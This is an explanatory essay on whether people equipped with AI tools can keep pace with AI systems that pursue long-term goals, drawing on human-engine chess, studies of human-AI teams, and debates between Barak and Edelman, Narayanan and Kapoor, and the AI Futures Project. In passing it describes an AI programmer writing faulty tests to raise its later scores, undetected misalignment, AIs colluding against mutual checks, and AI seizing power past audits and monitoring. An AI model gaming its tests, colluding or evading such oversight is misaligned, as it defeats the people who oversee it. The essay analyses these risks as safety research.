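For short-range advantages to give an AI power of its own, the AI would also have to keep some of what it earned, or people would have to give it more and more control in return for good results. When an AI working as an engineer designs a better engine, its employer gets the money and decides what to do next. Barak and Edelman expect people to keep the benefits and use AIs with only short-term goals to compete against any AI with long-term goals.

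## Can people with AI tools keep up?

The Go and chess programs described so far mostly beat people who had no program of their own. A government facing a hostile AI would have other AI systems working for it. Barak and Edelman therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with unaided people. In their comparison, the AI makes its own long-term plans, while the people use AI for shorter tasks, such as designing a bridge or writing software to a specification. If people's tools improve as fast as the AI they face, that AI could become far more capable than an unaided person and still not win.

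### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other staffed entirely by AI. Their engineering is equally good, so the all-AI firm pulls ahead only if an AI chief executive is much better than a human one. Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be, because they think extra intelligence helps least with long-range plans.

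If this argument is right, people would not lose control just because someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals. Such AIs would also have to be so much more useful than other AIs, in several important fields, that anyone who refused to use them would fall badly behind. They would have to be stronger than future humans with their own AI, which is harder than being stronger than humans today.

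The human chief executive is clearly handicapped by her need to understand the plans she approves. If an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to increase the firm's market share, she can follow the reasoning and later check the market share. But some good plans may have no short explanation. When a chess program sacrifices its queen, the full justification may be an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. If the executive rejects every plan that lacks a short explanation, she loses whatever the good ones would have earned.

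Barak and Edelman think a person with AI tools loses little by being unable to match an AI's elaborate plans, because such plans rarely work in an unpredictable world. A reader replied that an AI needs only one such plan to work. This objection is weak in ordinary business, where a single clever deal rarely gives a lasting advantage, but stronger if one success would be permanent, as a seizure of power might be.

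### Does a tool make its user more intelligent?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They say that people's abilities depend much more on knowledge and tools than on biology.

Narayanan returned to the point in a July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said a visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent because of our tools, though our brains are no better than theirs. He regards AI as another such tool, so progress in AI also makes people more capable. He thinks people augmented by AI can win a race against AI acting alone.

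The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, expects AI to start improving itself and leave people far behind. It published its scenario *AI 2027* two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group disputes the claim that people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. It agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It says that would be like learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. In 1980, professional pundits seemed to be the best forecasters. Superforecasters later beat them, and teams of superforecasters with software did better still.

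In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never proposed a biological limit. They accept that better polls make elections easier to forecast and that AI can improve forecasters' methods. They deny only that forecasting is like chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a decisive advantage. They think a well-trained team with fairly simple tools can reach almost all the achievable accuracy.

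This clarification makes their position easier to defend but harder to test. If a forecaster's tools include the best AI, she can copy its answers and tie with it while contributing nothing. A more informative test is whether she and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The AI Futures Project cites a parody paper that argues that machines larger than people are impossible, partly on the ground that a person and the train they stand on are together larger than either alone. The train, however, accounts for nearly all of the combined size.

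In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement of what they agree on, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They think this is unlikely because they expect such a system to need years of real-world feedback. Both sides also expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but in mathematics, at least, it was making major discoveries in 2026.

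### Chess with a computer on each side

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that are better than they are. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

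In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and engines enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which positions to examine and at comparing answers when the engines disagreed. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method of working with machines could beat strong players with a worse one.

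According to Barak and Edelman, teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. In a 2014 tournament, the teams still won 53 games to the engines' 42. But engines kept improving, so people had fewer mistakes to catch. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero arrived in 2017, presumably because people no longer helped their teams. The change has no exact date, but if it happened around 2017, people remained useful for about twenty years after the best machine overtook the best player.

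In *correspondence chess*, people still play with engines at the highest level, and the international federation that runs the world championship allows any software. Players send their moves over the internet and usually have several days for each one. Before engines were strong, these tournaments produced plenty of wins, but by the early 2020s, more than 90 percent of games in the championship finals were draws.

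Someone who thinks people can keep up could cite this as support. An unaided grandmaster would lose badly to these players, but anyone with a good engine and enough patience can usually draw against them. Similarly, people facing a hostile AI might only need to keep what they already have, rather than defeat it.

But the draws depend on two features of correspondence chess. First, the players have almost equal tools, since the best engines are free or cheap. A player with a ten-year-old engine would be in much more trouble. Second, the game starts from a position that both sides can hold. Organisers of engine tournaments often choose uneven openings because top engines draw so many games from the normal starting position. In Go, the scoring rules usually include a half-point that makes draws impossible, so even a tiny advantage decides the game. A race to patent a drug resembles Go in this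 respect, whereas defending a border may be more like chess.

Correspondence chess also doesn't show that the people contribute much. Someone who always played the engine's first choice would probably draw most games too.

### When does a person improve an AI's work?

Suppose an AI and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person is right 80 percent of the time. When the two disagree, they toss a coin to decide whose answer to use.

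| AI's accuracy alone | How often the person is right when they disagree | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 31% | 85% |
| 99% | 4% | 89.5% |

A person working with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time does better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone. The person improves on the AI only by overruling it selectively enough that more than half of the changes are corrections. This gets harder as the AI improves. When the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the person is right in only about one in 26 disagreements and has to recognise which one.

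In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding people usually hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, and teams did better at creating things such as text or images. Most of these experiments used AI far weaker than today's.

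Later medical studies are more mixed. In early 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues reported an experiment in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only their usual resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Members of the public using AI did much worse than the AI alone in a study that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models, which dated from 2024, named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the full description directly. People using the same models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than a control group using their usual methods. Many left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from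 the model's suggestions. A better model could ask for the missing symptoms, so this problem may shrink.

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In February 2026, METR judged that newer tools probably did save time, but it had trouble measuring how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

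Whether a person can usefully check an AI also depends on how predictable its failures are. Narayanan points out that an accuracy of 70 percent can describe an AI that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, or one that has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. People can do the remaining tasks themselves in the first case, but have to check everything in the second. His team found that AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This unreliability gives people a role for now, but better engineering could remove that role.

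The evidence from mathematics in 2026 is mixed. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Mazor and Pass supplied the main ideas for a much simpler proof. Even when an AI finds a result, people can still do a good deal to help find the clearest explanation.

### Will people have tools as strong as their rival?

Barak and Edelman hope that developers can take useful parts out of a powerful AI with long-term goals and turn them into safer tools. They again cite chess, where AlphaZero's success inspired improvements to Stockfish, an engine of a different design. Stockfish then overtook engines of AlphaZero's type.

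But Stockfish's programmers could learn from AlphaZero because DeepMind had published its methods and many of its games. An AI trying to outdo people would have no reason to publish. People also don't always have access to the strongest existing systems. The models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in late 2026 were unreleased, so most defenders could not have used them to look for the same weaknesses. If a rival's AI is six months ahead of everyone else's tools, that lead might be tolerable when progress is slow, but decisive if six months brought the improvement that now takes five years. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

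### Will the tools serve the people who use them?

An AI adviser that works for the other side is worse than no adviser. Barak and Edelman think that AI trained only on short tasks would have no reason to do so. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score for that task, and then score well on every later one. They argue that an AI trained to do each task well, without regard to the others, wouldn't accept the low score.

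Barak and Edelman give an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that learned to predict the next word. It could make its own text very easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over, though the first few words would be surprising. It doesn't do this, because its training never rewarded it for a whole sequence of its own words. Barak and Edelman admit that training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident. The protection from short tasks also weakens as companies train AI for the longer projects that customers want it to finish.

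The two camps' joint statement recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not behave as people want. Both camps expect this to remain true on the current path, with misalignment that tests often don't detect. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can control such systems anyway, through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system may do. The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures help while AI is close to human ability. It compares relying on them beyond that point to using ordinary internet security against a national intelligence agency. A good password stops most thieves, but the agency can tamper with the phone. Spy agencies therefore also need loyal employees.

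Asking several AIs to check one another is safer than relying on one, if they don't share the same faults or collude. People can also check an AI's answer themselves when checking an answer is easier than finding one, but they may lose the skills this requires. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of a common precancerous type in 28 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 percent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Narayanan warns of a similar "dependence spiral" and tries to master a task himself before using AI for it.

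### Can people work fast enough?

Correspondence chess makes it unusually easy for the human half of the team to contribute, because the rules give a player days to think. In a three-minute game, a player who stopped to consult an engine and weigh its advice would soon run out of time, and opponents outside chess don't have to wait for a person to think either.

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing code was about a third of the work, so even an AI that does it instantly makes the whole project only 1.5 times faster. He uses this to explain why programmers still have jobs, but it also puts them under a limit that an AI doing all of the work would not have. If people keep doing the other two-thirds at human speed, they can never be more than 1.5 times faster than before,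 however good their tools become.

People with AI tools would fall less far behind on projects where everyone has to wait for experiments. Narayanan notes that clinical trials for a new treatment can take 10 to 15 years, so designing the drug in a day instead of a year would save less than a tenth of the total time. An all-AI company would have a much bigger advantage in software, finance or computer security, where tests can take seconds.

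People also take time to adopt new tools. Factory owners first put electric motors where their steam engines had been and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day.

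The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the average ones. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works. This is a good reason to think some people will keep up, but a small company that keeps pace with its own AI could end up with far more power than the public or its elected government.

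Another way to help people keep up is to slow the AI down. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Semafor reports that it also calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. A delay would give people time to learn to use their tools, and spreading power would make it less likely that one side had much better tools than the other. But the agreement would work only if every major participant kept to it.

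In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, propose that companies train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself alone. They argue that this is both safer and easier to achieve. Companies would have a commercial reason to do this for as long as joint teams made faster progress than AI alone. After that, a company that kept people in its research teams would be accepting slower progress for the sake of safety, and its competitors might not be willing to do the same.
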